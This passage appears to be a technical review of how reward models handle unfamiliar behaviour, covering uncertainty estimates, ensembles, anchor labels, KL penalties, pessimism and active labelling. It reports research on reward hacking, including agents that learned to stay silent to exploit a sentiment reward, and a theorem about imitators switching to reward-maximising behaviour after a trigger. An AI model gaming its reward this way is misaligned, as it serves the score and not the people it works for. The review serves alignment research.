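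In the experiments, the pull towards 50% was far from complete. With the team's settings (v = 1 and τ = 0.001), a pair that no label affected would have a variance of 1,000 and a u of about 100. But u was below 1.45 for 98% of the pairs in both test benchmarks, and it never reached 10. A gap of 2 still gives a prediction of 80% when u is 1.45, so u served mainly to rank pairs from more to less familiar. The benchmark pairs may really have been close to the training pairs, or the training examples may have covered most of the directions that 4,096 random features allow, which would make the variance low almost everywhere. The published results aren't enough to tell these explanations apart. The distance guarantee also doesn't cover the whole network, because the team applied spectral normalisation only to the last block.

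The model started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned from 6,766 human-labelled pairs in the HelpSteer2-Preference dataset. The new output layer lowered accuracy only slightly. The model scored 87.3% on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning, compared with 87.7% with an ordinary output layer. On RM-Bench, it scored 68.0%, compared with 68.7%.

Average uncertainty was higher on RewardBench and RM-Bench than on held-out pairs from the training dataset, and accuracy fell as uncertainty rose. Xu and colleagues report rank correlations of −0.21 on RewardBench and −0.23 on RM-Bench. With thousands of pairs, these correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but they are weak, and many uncertain predictions were correct. They may also partly reflect how hard the pairs are to judge rather than how far they are from the training data.

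### Sending uncertain pairs to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues used the uncertainty u to decide when to consult DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length before choosing the better response. It is more accurate than the reward model but too slow to judge every pair during training. Whenever u exceeded a threshold, they replaced the reward model's prediction with DeepSeek-R1's. For comparison, they sent DeepSeek-R1 the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

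| Pairs sent to the judge | RewardBench, most uncertain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, most uncertain | RM-Bench, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3 | 87.3 | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| About 2% | 88.0 | 87.2 | 68.7 | 68.5 |
| 9–11% | 89.2 | 87.5 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 24–27% | 90.6 | 88.2 | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 42–44% | 91.6 | 89.1 | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 92.3 | 92.3 | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Sending the judge the most uncertain 42% of pairs on RewardBench achieved 86% of the improvement the judge could provide, and sending 44% on RM-Bench achieved 69%. The judge took longer on uncertain pairs, but the method still saved time. It reached 89.2% on RewardBench in 245 seconds, while choosing pairs at random took 541 seconds to reach 89.1%.

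The safety questions in RewardBench are an exception. At the largest partial budget, accuracy on them was 90.0% when the team sent uncertain pairs to the judge and 91.6% when it sent random ones. The judge alone scored 91.1%, so there was little to gain, but for this category the uncertainty estimates didn't identify the pairs where the judge would help most.

Random choice is also a weak baseline. A developer could instead send the better judge the pairs with the smallest predicted gap, which requires no Gaussian process. Xu and colleagues didn't test this, but they expect it to help less because a small gap can mean that people disagree, which leaves the judge no error to correct.

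The team then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 19,456 requests, with four sampled responses to each. On Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares a policy's answers with those of an older GPT-4 model, the win rate rose from 24.5% before training to 28.1% after training with the reward model alone. It reached 29.8% when the judge decided the most uncertain 18% of pairs, and 28.5% when the judge decided about as many random pairs. The margin of error is about two points either way, so no single comparison is conclusive. However, choosing pairs by uncertainty beat choosing them at random at all three budgets on both Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0, which makes a small real benefit plausible. Results on MT-Bench were mixed.

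At a threshold of 1.30, 42–44% of the benchmark pairs went to the judge, but only 9% of the pairs from policy training did. Either the policy's responses stayed close to the labelled data during this short training run, or the uncertainty estimate did not reflect how they had changed. A longer run that optimises the score harder would be a more informative test.

### Bayesian heads and adapters

A Bayesian linear head is a smaller change to an ordinary reward model. The developer freezes the hidden states and treats the weights w of the final layer as uncertain, with a Gaussian prior centred on 0. A Laplace approximation gives the posterior, as in SNGP, but with the hidden states themselves in place of random features. As *RewardUQ* sets out, the score is r = w·h at the best-fitting weights, and its variance is hᵀH⁻¹h, where

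H = λI + sum over comparisons of p(1 − p) ddᵀ.

Here d is the difference between the hidden states of the preferred and rejected responses, and λ sets the strength of the prior.

This is a Gaussian process with a linear kernel, so its variance grows with distance, but its mean extrapolates instead of returning to 0. The prior helps only when a hidden state is orthogonal to every labelled difference, in which case the score is exactly 0. An ordinary head would keep its random initial score there.

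Measuring the uncertainty of two scores separately can also overstate the uncertainty about which response is better. *RewardUQ* gives each response a range around its score and compares the top of one range with the bottom of the other. Suppose the hidden states of two nearly identical responses are (0, 3) and (0, 3.1), the labels bear only on the first feature, and λ is 1. Both scores are 0, and their standard deviations are 3 and 3.1. With ranges of half a standard deviation on each side, the paper's setting for this method, the predicted probability that the first response is better ranges from 4.5% to 95.5%. But the gap between the scores has a standard deviation of only 0.1, and applying the same rule to the gap gives a range of 48.8% to 51.2%. The first range is wide mostly because it includes uncertainty that the two responses share, which cancels when one score is subtracted from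 the other.

Laplace-LoRA extends the idea beyond the final layer. LoRA fine-tuning freezes the original language model and trains a small set of added weights, called an adapter. *RewardUQ* cites *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, a 2024 workshop paper by Yang and colleagues, as an example of a Laplace approximation over an adapter. The usual version treats the score as roughly linear in the adapter's weights near their trained values, so the variance of the score of behaviour z is j(z)ᵀΣj(z), where j(z) lists how sensitive the score is to each weight and Σ is the weights' posterior covariance.

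Laplace-LoRA centres its approximation on the trained weights, so the mean score is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning and extrapolates in the same way. The method adds only a variance, which tends to be large when a score depends on combinations of weights that the labels didn't constrain. The variance doesn't necessarily grow with distance from the labelled examples. A developer who wants unfamiliar behaviour to score near 0 has to add a rule that uses the variance, such as a penalty.

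### Ensembles

An ensemble estimates uncertainty by training several reward models and measuring how much their scores differ. *RewardUQ* tests one with 20 small neural networks on top of a frozen language model and another with eight LoRA adapters. The average of the members' scores serves as the prediction and their standard deviation as the uncertainty. Each member minimises

The reward model's training loss adds two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. The first is λ times the average squared change in the model's weights since the start of training. The second is γ times the average of (r(chosen) + r(rejected))² over the comparisons, where r is the reward the model assigns to a response.

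The λ term keeps each member near its random starting values. Training makes the members agree on the labelled comparisons but not on inputs the labels don't affect, so their scores should spread out there.

The γ term centres each pair of scores on zero. If one member scores two responses 3 and 1, and another scores them −5 and −7, both predict a gap of 2, but the standard deviation of the first response's score is 5.7. After centring, both members give +1 and −1, so the false disagreement disappears. Hong and colleagues' penalty squares the average of a whole batch. The γ term squares each pair's sum separately, so it also stops scores for different requests from drifting apart. *RewardUQ* calls centring crucial, but the best settings it found switched off one term or the other for several of the language models.

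The mean of an ensemble returns to a default only approximately, and only on inputs that the labels don't affect. On those inputs, each member keeps a random score, and averaging brings the result close to 0. With 20 members, the average still has a standard deviation about 22% as large as a single member's, and with eight it is 35%. But labels affect nearly every input to some extent, and where they do, the members extrapolate in similar ways. If all 20 have learned that longer answers are better, all 20 will give a very long answer a high score, and the small spread will look like confidence. Liu and colleagues say the same of ensembles in general, noting that an ensemble is overconfident far from the data if every member is.

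A variant that takes less compute uses a single model trained with DPO and randomly switches off parts of its last hidden state, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. Twenty random patterns give 20 implicit scores for each response. This produces a spread of scores without training 20 models, but it doesn't make the average score return to 0 either.

### How the methods compare

*RewardUQ* compares four of these designs: the ensemble of small networks, the LoRA ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and the Bayesian linear head. It omits SNGP and Laplace-LoRA. The team trained the models on three preference datasets of about 62,000, 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench. They started either from general Qwen 3 language models or from Skywork reward models, which are Qwen 3 models that another team had fine-tuned on 26 million comparisons.

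A prediction counts as confident if the ranges for the two responses don't overlap. The main measure, a ranking score, rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. If A is accuracy, C is the share of all pairs that are confident and correct, and F is the share that are confident and wrong, the score is

C / (A + 0.2(1 − A)) − F / ((1 − A) + 0.2A).

For example, suppose a model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, and is confident about 40 of those and 4 of its 20 mistakes. It scores 0.40/0.84 − 0.04/0.36, or about 0.37. If it were confident about 10 of its mistakes, the score would drop to 0.20.

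The starting model mattered most. The Bayesian head and the ensemble of small networks can't change the language model's hidden states, and both did much better with Skywork reward models than with general Qwen 3 models. With the Qwen 3 models, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and dropout, which also train the language model. The Bayesian head scored highest in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks beat it on the smallest dataset. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies, which began with general language models, would have benefited from starting with a reward model.

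Part of that gain probably comes from having far more labels, because the Skywork models had already learned from about 400 times as many comparisons as the smallest dataset contains. The Bayesian head's variance measures only how well the new comparisons cover the hidden states, so it can be high for behaviour that the earlier labels covered well.

The ranking score improved less and less as the models grew, which the team attributes to overconfidence. The number of confident correct predictions increased, but the number of confident errors didn't fall as fast.

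All four methods were reasonably well calibrated. *RewardUQ* reports that the predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average, and that the error in the upper and lower bounds stayed below 4 points. The second measure is lenient because it counts an error only when the observed frequency falls outside the bounds, so a model that always gave a range of 0% to 100% would have no error. The error in the bounds rose sharply when the ensemble of small networks was used with the largest general model, which has 32 billion parameters.

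These results cover predictions on one benchmark of mostly chat-like text. *RewardUQ* deliberately leaves out policy training, and it doesn't measure how uncertainty changes as behaviour moves further from the labelled examples. A method could rank first on the benchmark and still give a high score, with low uncertainty, to an agent action unlike anything in its data.

### Labels that fix the zero point

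None of these methods gives a reward of 0 a meaning that people would recognise. Centring puts 0 midway between a good answer and a worse one, and the pairwise model has no zero point. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) adds a second kind of label that can set the zero point.

Their model describes each response with a mean score r and a standard deviation s. Here s represents disagreement among raters, not missing data. The probability that a rater prefers response 1 to response 2 is

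Φ((r₁ − r₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)).

Comparisons can't determine r and s completely. Adding a constant to every r leaves the probabilities unchanged, as in the Bradley-Terry model, and so does doubling every r and every s. The size of s therefore can't be interpreted until the scale is fixed.

Anchor labels record whether a response is above each of two fixed quality thresholds, for example "acceptable" and "good". Call the thresholds τ₁ and τ₂, and let z₁ and z₂ be the values at which Φ equals the share of raters who put the response above each one. Then

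s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s·z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and +1, and 84% of raters put a response above the lower one and 31% above the higher. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −0.5, which gives s = 1.33 and r = 0.33. Two thresholds are enough because there are two unknowns, s and r. The Bradley-Terry model already fixes the amount of noise, so it needs only one threshold to set its zero. If developers use the same thresholds for every request, scores also become comparable between requests, which comparisons alone can't achieve.

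With suitable anchors, a developer could put 0 at the point where people start to find a behaviour acceptable, which would give a return to 0 a clear meaning. Fang and colleagues didn't do this in their experiments. Few preference datasets contain anchor labels, so they generated them with other reward models or from quality ratings by AI judges or people. They then subtracted the average score and set the thresholds at two percentiles of the resulting scores, so their 0 is still close to the score of an average training response, whether or not that response is acceptable.

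They report better predictions and better policies on four datasets in which raters often disagreed. But their proof that anchors determine r and s applies only to the kinds of response in the data. Both r and s come from linear heads on a shared language model, so neither necessarily returns to a default value for unfamiliar behaviour. A score of −2 might mean "well below acceptable" for a chat answer but be an unsupported extrapolation for an agent that deletes a backup.

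## Which score an unfamiliar behaviour should get

Suppose raters have marked a customer-support agent's conversations +1 or −1. In every +1 conversation the agent solved the customer's problem and the customer said thank you, and in every −1 conversation neither happened. A rule that scores conversations by whether the problem was solved fits these labels perfectly, and so does a rule that scores them by whether the customer said thank you. The two rules give different scores to a conversation in which the agent fixes the problem but the customer hangs up without saying thank you, and to one in which the agent fixes nothing but earns thanks through flattery.

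A developer who averages the two rules' scores gives both new conversations 0. A more pessimistic developer takes the lower score and gives both −1. A third might extrapolate, assuming that the raters cared about solved problems, and give +1 to the fix and −1 to the flattery. Most people would agree with the extrapolated scores here, but the labels fit the opposite scores equally well. In a Gaussian process the developer sets the default score through the prior mean, while most other reward models need a separate rule.

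### What a neutral score leaves alone

The best argument for a neutral score comes from the formula for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Let π_ref(y) be the reference policy's probability for response y, r(y) the response's score, and β the weight on the penalty (the inverse of the β in the earlier version of this formula). The new policy π should maximise

Σ π(y)·r(y) − β Σ π(y)·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

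with probabilities that add up to 1. Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero, as in the short proof in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), gives log π(y) = log π_ref(y) + r(y)/β + a constant. So π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β), and for any two responses

π(y₁)/π(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) × e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β).

If both responses are unfamiliar and have the same score, the exponent is 0 and the last factor is 1. If the reference policy is three times as likely to give y₁ as y₂, the optimised policy is too. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference policy as a prior and the scores as evidence. In this reading, a constant score doesn't favour one unfamiliar behaviour over another.

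Giving every unfamiliar response the same score also stops a search for high scores from picking out the ones the model most overrates. In the earlier invented example, ten of 1,000 responses were unfamiliar, their scores had errors with a standard deviation of 3, and the highest-scoring response had an average true quality of 1.1. If all ten get a score of 0, the search picks the best familiar response and the average rises to about 3.2.

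That only works because the example contains good familiar responses. Suppose every familiar option scores −0.2 and a novel one scores 0. Best-of-N then picks the novel option whenever it appears. If the reference policy produces it 1% of the time, it will appear in 63% of batches of 100 samples. With a KL penalty, the novel option's probability rises from 1% to 1.5% at β = 0.5, to 6.9% at β = 0.1 and to 99.6% at β = 0.02.

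Zero is usually close to the average labelled response's score, and there's little reason to expect untested behaviour to be that good. A random change to a working program, for example, is more likely to break it than to improve it. But where unfamiliar behaviours do average 0, choosing one over a behaviour known to score −0.2 is right on average.

A developer could move the default instead of fixing it at 0. To keep the unfamiliar group's total probability where the reference policy had it, the group's score has to be

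c = β log(average of e^(r/β) over the familiar responses),

where the average weights each response by its probability under the reference policy. If every familiar option scores −0.2, then c is −0.2 and the novel option stays at 1%. If half of them score +1 and half −1, with β = 0.5, c is +0.66. A score of 0 would then cut the novel option's share to about 0.3%.

### Whether the reference policy can be trusted

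If all unfamiliar behaviours get the same score, the reference policy determines the choice among them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to this policy may give little protection in new situations, even if it learned by imitating trustworthy people.

Part of the problem is that KL divergence isn't symmetric. Imitation training heavily penalises a model for giving low probability to things people did, but barely penalises it for giving a little probability to things people never do. Suppose people never delete backups, but the imitator gives deletion a probability of 0.1%. A new policy that matches the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from people.

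Their main theorem is about an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how people behave and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any hypothesis that predicts people well, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some event first happens, then predicts reward-maximising behaviour. No data can distinguish the two before the event, so the second hypothesis keeps its weight relative to the first, which depends only on how much longer its program is. If the switch takes 20 extra bits, the relative weight is about one in a million, and a policy that follows the second hypothesis forever after the event has a total divergence from the imitator of at most about 14 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

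The bound doesn't depend on how long the agent runs or how cautious the people were. More imitation data helps only by using up simple events that could serve as the trigger, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extremely slowly. They don't attribute the problem to KL divergence itself, and they show that limiting total variation distance, another common measure, would do worse even with a perfect copy of the trusted people, because only actions that maximise the flawed reward would gain probability.

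An experiment tested part of this with Mixtral-8x7B, an open language model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation and earned a reward between 0 and 1 for the positive sentiment of each reply from a simulated student. The reference policy was Mixtral, and the agent had a divergence budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. The agents learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. Silence also leads to more silence, so the strategy used almost none of the divergence budget after the first few steps. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's conversations to those of the 10-nat agent 85% of the time, and to those of the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

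Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who keeps answering a student with silence. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the 10-nat agent had probably moved much further from real teachers than from Mixtral's imitation of them. But they acknowledge that silence was simple for reasons other than maximising reward, so the experiment doesn't confirm that step of their theory. Real language models are also far from the theorem's ideal imitator.

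The result also depends on where the reward scale puts zero. Rewards were never negative, and every empty exchange added half a point to the total. If neutral sentiment had counted as 0, empty exchanges would have added nothing, although the agent might have found another way to exploit the reward.

### Pessimism about unknown unknowns

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, had already used twin hypotheses to argue for caution. Their agent assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. It collects the most probable models until their probabilities total, say, 95%, and then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across those models. It can also defer to a mentor, either a person or a policy known to be safe.

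An agent that judges plans by their worst case can avoid an event that has never happened, such as wiping a company's backups, without anyone describing the event or labelling it as bad. The agent's experience can't rule out a world model that matches the true one until the event and then gives rewards of 0 for ever. If the agent is considering that model, any plan that causes the event is worth nothing in the worst case, so the agent does something else or defers to the mentor.

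The guarantee holds with probability at least

1 − (1 − p)/(c·w),

where p is the share of belief that the agent covers, w is its initial belief in the true model, and c is the twin's weight relative to the true model. With w = 0.1 and c = 0.01, covering 95% guarantees nothing, because the formula gives a negative number. A 99% guarantee needs p = 99.999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that w can be much larger if the agent starts after a long period of watching the mentor. But c will be small for any event that takes a long description, at least if the agent's prior favours simple models.

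The agent's performance eventually matches or exceeds its mentor's, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. In one example, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by flipping a fair coin, although heads gives a reward of 1 and tails only ½. However pessimistic the agent is, it ends up picking heads more than half the time. These results hold only in the limit of unlimited time and assume that the true world is among the agent's models. Cohen and Hutter say that the agent is computable in practice only for very simple sets of models.

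Cohen and colleagues' 2024 proposal applies the same idea to the reference policy. Their pessimistic imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people gives it. If three plausible models give deleting the backups probabilities of 0%, 1% and 5%, the imitator gives it 0%, and no policy with a finite KL divergence from the imitator can delete them. When the models disagree, the imitator's probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability. If one of the plausible models is correct, a policy is always at least as close to the trusted people as it is to the imitator. Nobody yet knows how to compute a good approximation of the imitator, so the proposal remains untested.

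### How large the penalty should be

A developer with an ordinary reward model can't search over all possible worlds, but can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each score. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a size for the penalty. They treat the score of a response as a random variable with distribution p and imagine an adversary who can replace p with any other distribution Q, for a fee of β times the KL divergence between Q and p. The effective score is the lowest total of average score and fee that the adversary can reach:

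−β log(average of e^(−r/β) under p).

If p is Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the adversary does best by shifting it downwards without changing its shape. Shifting it by d costs βd²/(2σ²), so the total is μ − d + βd²/(2σ²). This is lowest at d = σ²/β, which gives

effective score = μ − σ²/(2β).

With μ = 0 and σ = 1, the effective score is −1 for β = 0.5 and −5 for β = 0.1. The policy formula divides this score by β again, which increases the penalty's effect on probabilities. For β = 0.5, the penalty multiplies the response's weight by e^(−2), or about 0.14. For β = 0.1, the factor is e^(−50), which effectively rules the response out.

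This solves the problem of a novel option scoring 0 when every familiar one scores −0.2. With β = 0.5, the novel option's probability falls from 1% to 0.2%, whereas a score of 0 would have raised it to 1.5%.

A Gaussian process whose kernel fades with distance gives all behaviours far from every label the same mean and variance. The pessimistic score is then also the same for all of them, so the odds among unfamiliar behaviours again stay as the reference policy had them, with all of that policy's problems. In such a model, neutrality and pessimism differ only in how much probability the unfamiliar group gets as a whole.

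The derivation penalises uncertainty because it assumes an adversary. Hahami and colleagues show that if the developer instead treats policy training as Bayesian inference and averages over the uncertain score, the effective score is μ + σ²/(2β), so with σ = 1 and β = 0.1, an unfamiliar response would get a bonus of 5. Assuming an adversary seems reasonable when a policy is searching for errors, and much less so when a person is grading ordinary answers. Hahami and colleagues also use the same β for the adversary's penalty and the policy's penalty, a choice they make for simplicity.

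Three earlier rules for combining an ensemble's scores are special cases of the exact formula. A very large β gives the average score, a very small one gives the lowest score, and the Gaussian formula gives the average minus a multiple of the variance. The Gaussian formula can penalise disagreement too heavily. If eight members score a response +1 and two score it −1, the average is 0.6 and the estimated variance is 0.71. For β = 0.1, the Gaussian formula gives −2.96, although no member scored the response below −1. The exact formula gives −0.84. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian formula for small ensembles because a single low score can dominate the exact formula's result, but they note that with five members the variance estimate has a typical error of 71%.

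### Penalising unfamiliar answers in practice

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested a penalty of this kind on best-of-N. In reinforcement learning, "curiosity" means rewarding an agent for reaching states that a small network predicts badly, since bad predictions suggest that the state is new. Yu and colleagues turn this reward into a penalty. They train a small network on the language model's typical responses to predict the hidden state that a frozen reward model computes for each one. The network's predictions are worse for unusual responses, so its squared error measures how unusual a response is. They subtract a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and pick the response with the highest result.

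The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the network learned only from that model's answers to training questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The tests used new GSM8K questions, harder maths questions from MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, which is mostly not maths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best N and then at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
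|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3, 71.5 | 11.5, 8.5 | 17.3, 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, 80.3 | 13.6, 11.9 | 22.9, 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6, 81.1 | 12.3, 10.1 | 18.5, 11.0 |

Combining the penalty with the reward model worked best on familiar questions. On the other two sets, adding the reward model's scores to the penalty lowered accuracy, by 11 points on BigBench-Hard at N = 512, even though the penalty contains no information about which answers people prefer. With N = 1 there is nothing to select, so all three methods start from the same accuracy, which can't have been much above 17.3% on BigBench-Hard. The penalty alone improved on that by about five points.

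Yu and colleagues say this result occurs because the reward model falls back on superficial signs of quality when problems are much harder than those it was trained on. Their examples suggest that the penalty works largely by favouring a familiar format. The instructions asked for the final answer on a marked last line. On one question, the reward model's first choice out of 1,000 was a long, wrong answer without that line, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. On another, a short, correct answer with the line went from 976th to first. If the grading program has trouble with answers in other formats, choosing the usual format would raise accuracy even if the reasoning were no better.

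So the off-domain results are stronger evidence against extrapolated scores than for subtracting a penalty. The subtraction left too much of the bad score in place. A Gaussian process would also have reduced the reward model's contribution, because its mean moves back toward its prior value with distance from the labelled examples. Using the penalty alone is close to having the language model answer as it usually does, which worked well in these tests.

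Yu and colleagues also use distance from the language model's typical answers as a convenient proxy for distance from the answers that people labelled, but a policy can regularly produce kinds of answers that no rater saw. The method's accuracy depends heavily on the choice of features. The best accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 fell from 81.0% to 74.9% when the small network had to predict the output of a random network instead of the reward model's hidden state.

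### What pessimism costs

A penalty for uncertainty lowers the scores of good and bad new behaviours alike. With σ = 1 and β = 0.1, a new behaviour needs a predicted score of at least 4.8 to match a familiar one that scores −0.2. At a predicted score of 4.8, the model's probability that the new behaviour is worse is less than one in three million. With β = 0.5, the threshold is 0.8 and the probability is 16%.

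Cohen and Hutter's theorem likewise covers any unprecedented event, including good ones such as the first cure for a disease. The agent would leave it to its mentor to cause such an event. They cite Gaskett's 2003 experiments, which found that extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Yu and colleagues criticise an earlier method for rejecting better answers that are only slightly unusual, but their own penalty will also do this whenever a correct answer takes an unusual form.

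A pessimistic policy also tends to choose the most familiar behaviour. For a chat assistant this may be a refusal, which is usually harmless. But if an agent is running a hospital's computer system during a new kind of fault, the familiar behaviour could be worse than most of the alternatives.

### Extending a concept to new cases

Supporters of extrapolation think a capable AI system can't avoid applying human values to situations nobody has labelled, so it should learn to do this well. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) sets out this view. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author, has worked on the problem for years under the name "model splintering".

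Franklin and colleagues' main example is death. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the heart stopping, because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain always occurred together. Heart surgery then made it possible to stop a patient's heart without the other two following. An AI police officer using the old definition would count this as causing a death and arrest transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues say that nearly all human concepts are bundles of correlated features, and that a concept splinters when its features stop occurring together. Concept extrapolation means extending the concept to the new situation while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. When the concept is a goal or a preference, they call this value extrapolation.

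Neither a neutral nor a pessimistic score suits the surgeon's case, because a life-saving operation would get no credit under the first and be ruled out under the second. People extended the concept to cover such cases, as they regularly do with concepts in courts, parliaments and dictionaries.

The obvious objection is that the labels support every rule that fits them equally, so something else has to determine which rule a model learns. In machine learning, that is often simplicity. Franklin and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained on wolves in snow and foxes on grass, which may learn to tell white from green because that is the easiest difference to find. In CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end during training, agents learned to run to the right and ignored the coin when researchers moved it. Their primer describes what a solution should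 achieve but gives no algorithm for it. It also calls retraining on new data essential, which suggests that even they don't expect a fixed set of labels to be enough.

One reason not to give every unfamiliar behaviour the same default score is that this would throw away a lot of knowledge about human concepts that a language model has from its earlier training. But Clymer and colleagues' tests suggest that this knowledge can mislead a reward model as well as help it.

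One can allow for this by shrinking extrapolated scores towards zero, with less reliable scores shrunk further. In the invented example, true quality has a variance of 1 and the errors on unfamiliar responses have a variance of 9, so the best estimate of quality is the score times 1/(1 + 9). A score of +5 becomes +0.5. If the errors were as small as on familiar responses, the score would barely change. If the score carried no information about quality, the estimate would be neutral. The size of the errors is hard to estimate because doing so requires some labels from the unfamiliar region.

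Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, discusses a related dilemma in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*. It concerns a future system that keeps adjusting its desires to match a reward signal. If the adjustment continues, the system learns to exploit every flaw in the signal. If the designers stop it early, the system has to apply its existing desires to situations those desires were never fitted to, which is again the problem of concept extrapolation. Byrnes offers no neat solution, but he gives an example of extrapolation that works. People learn compassion from other people they can see and hear, but would still refuse to destroy a planet of distant, faceless aliens in return for a small treat.

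### When people have no settled preference

This discussion has assumed that an unfamiliar behaviour has a correct score, which the reward model may get wrong. Scott Alexander's essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* notes that the person with the strongest arm usually doesn't have the strongest grip, although the two are closely correlated. Something similar can happen with values. Two people whose ideas of a good life differ slightly may agree about every ordinary case but disagree completely about the best possible life, because an extreme case can score very high on one idea and poorly on the other. A single person may hold both ideas and never have had to choose between them.

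In that situation, extrapolating a score amounts to choosing for people rather than predicting what they want. A neutral score of 0 is also misleading, because it looks the same as a finding that people are indifferent. More labels may not settle the matter either, because the answers could depend on the wording of the question or on which comparison comes to mind first. Doctors and legislators, for example, had to decide on the modern definition of death, and they could reasonably have chosen a different one. A pessimistic score at least delays the behaviour while people decide, but asking them directly is better if there is time.

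### Choosing a default

The right score for an unfamiliar behaviour depends largely on the system's other options. If a familiar option is good, a neutral default score is usually enough, because the optimiser will choose the familiar option anyway. This is normally the case when a reward model ranks chat answers, and mistakes there do little harm. The default should still be no higher than the score of a typical familiar answer to the same request. Otherwise, when all the familiar answers are poor, the default will push the policy towards whatever is new.

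A pessimistic score is better for an unfamiliar behaviour when a mistake could be irreversible and there is a tolerable familiar option. Suppose a new behaviour gains 1 point over the familiar one if it works and loses 100 if it doesn't. It's worth trying only if the chance of failure is below 1 in 101, and few reward models can estimate that chance so precisely for behaviour unlike their training examples. If failure meant losing only 2 points, the new behaviour would be worth trying at any chance of failure below a third, and a large penalty would mostly rule out good behaviours. The harder a policy optimises the score, the stronger the case for a penalty, because the search will find behaviours that the model scores too highly.

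If every available option is unfamiliar, neutral and pessimistic defaults both leave the decision to the reference policy. Only an extrapolated score can rank the options, so a developer who can't consult a person has to choose between the extrapolation and the reference policy. I would want the extrapolation to have passed tests on similar shifts first, because Yu and colleagues' results on BigBench-Hard show how badly an untested extrapolation can perform.

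## Extending the labelled region by asking people

Neutral, pessimistic and extrapolated scores all substitute for a judgement that nobody has made. If there is time, a developer can ask a person for that judgement, and each answer extends the labelled region to behaviour it didn't cover before. People can answer only a limited number of questions, so it matters which ones the developer asks.

### Choosing the next question

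The behaviour with the highest posterior variance, where the model is most uncertain, is the obvious one to ask people to label, but it isn't always the most useful. In Bıyık and colleagues' mini-golf study, the robot learned more from informative questions than from random ones.

For example, a Gaussian process with a noise variance of 0.1 might score ten unlabelled behaviours. Nine of them are similar, each with a variance of 0.8 and a covariance of 0.7 with each of the other eight. The tenth is unlike the rest, with a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0 with each of them. Labelling the tenth reduces the total variance by 1²/1.1, or 0.91, and leaves the variances of the other nine unchanged. Labelling one of the nine reduces the total by (0.8² + 8 × 0.7²)/0.9, or 5.1.

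A label is also useless if no answer would change what the system does. Ideally, a developer would ask the question whose answer is expected to improve the final policy most. This expected improvement is called the value of information. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) point out that it can't be computed for realistic tasks, because it depends on the best policy after each possible answer. They use simpler rules instead, only one of which selects behaviour the reward model is uncertain about. Another selects the behaviour with the highest predicted reward, because the model can be confidently wrong about that behaviour and a search for uncertainty would never find the mistake.

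### Bayesian RLHF

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) combine uncertainty with predicted quality to choose which comparisons to ask people about. They note that the original RLHF method selected the comparisons on which an ensemble of reward models disagreed most, and that this made performance worse on some tasks.

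Their method, Bayesian RLHF, uses a reward model with a Laplace approximation over its final layer, so each response has a mean score and a variance. For each request, the language model writes several candidate responses. The method draws a random score for each candidate from the posterior distribution and takes the candidate with the highest draw as the first half of the comparison. It then picks a rival by the score

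J = α × (standardised predicted strength) + (1 − α) × (standardised uncertainty).

Strength is the rival's predicted win score, and uncertainty is the posterior variance of the probability that the first response beats the rival. Standardising means subtracting the average over the candidates and dividing by the standard deviation, which puts both terms on the same scale. With α = 0, the rival is the response whose comparison with the first is most uncertain, and with α = 1 it is a strong response. Uncertainty still affects selection at α = 1, because the random draw sometimes picks a first response whose score is poorly known.

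The experiment used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and requests from a dataset about helpful and harmless dialogue. PairRM, an existing reward model, took the place of human raters. The table shows the percentage of unseen requests for which the trained reward model predicted the preferred response.

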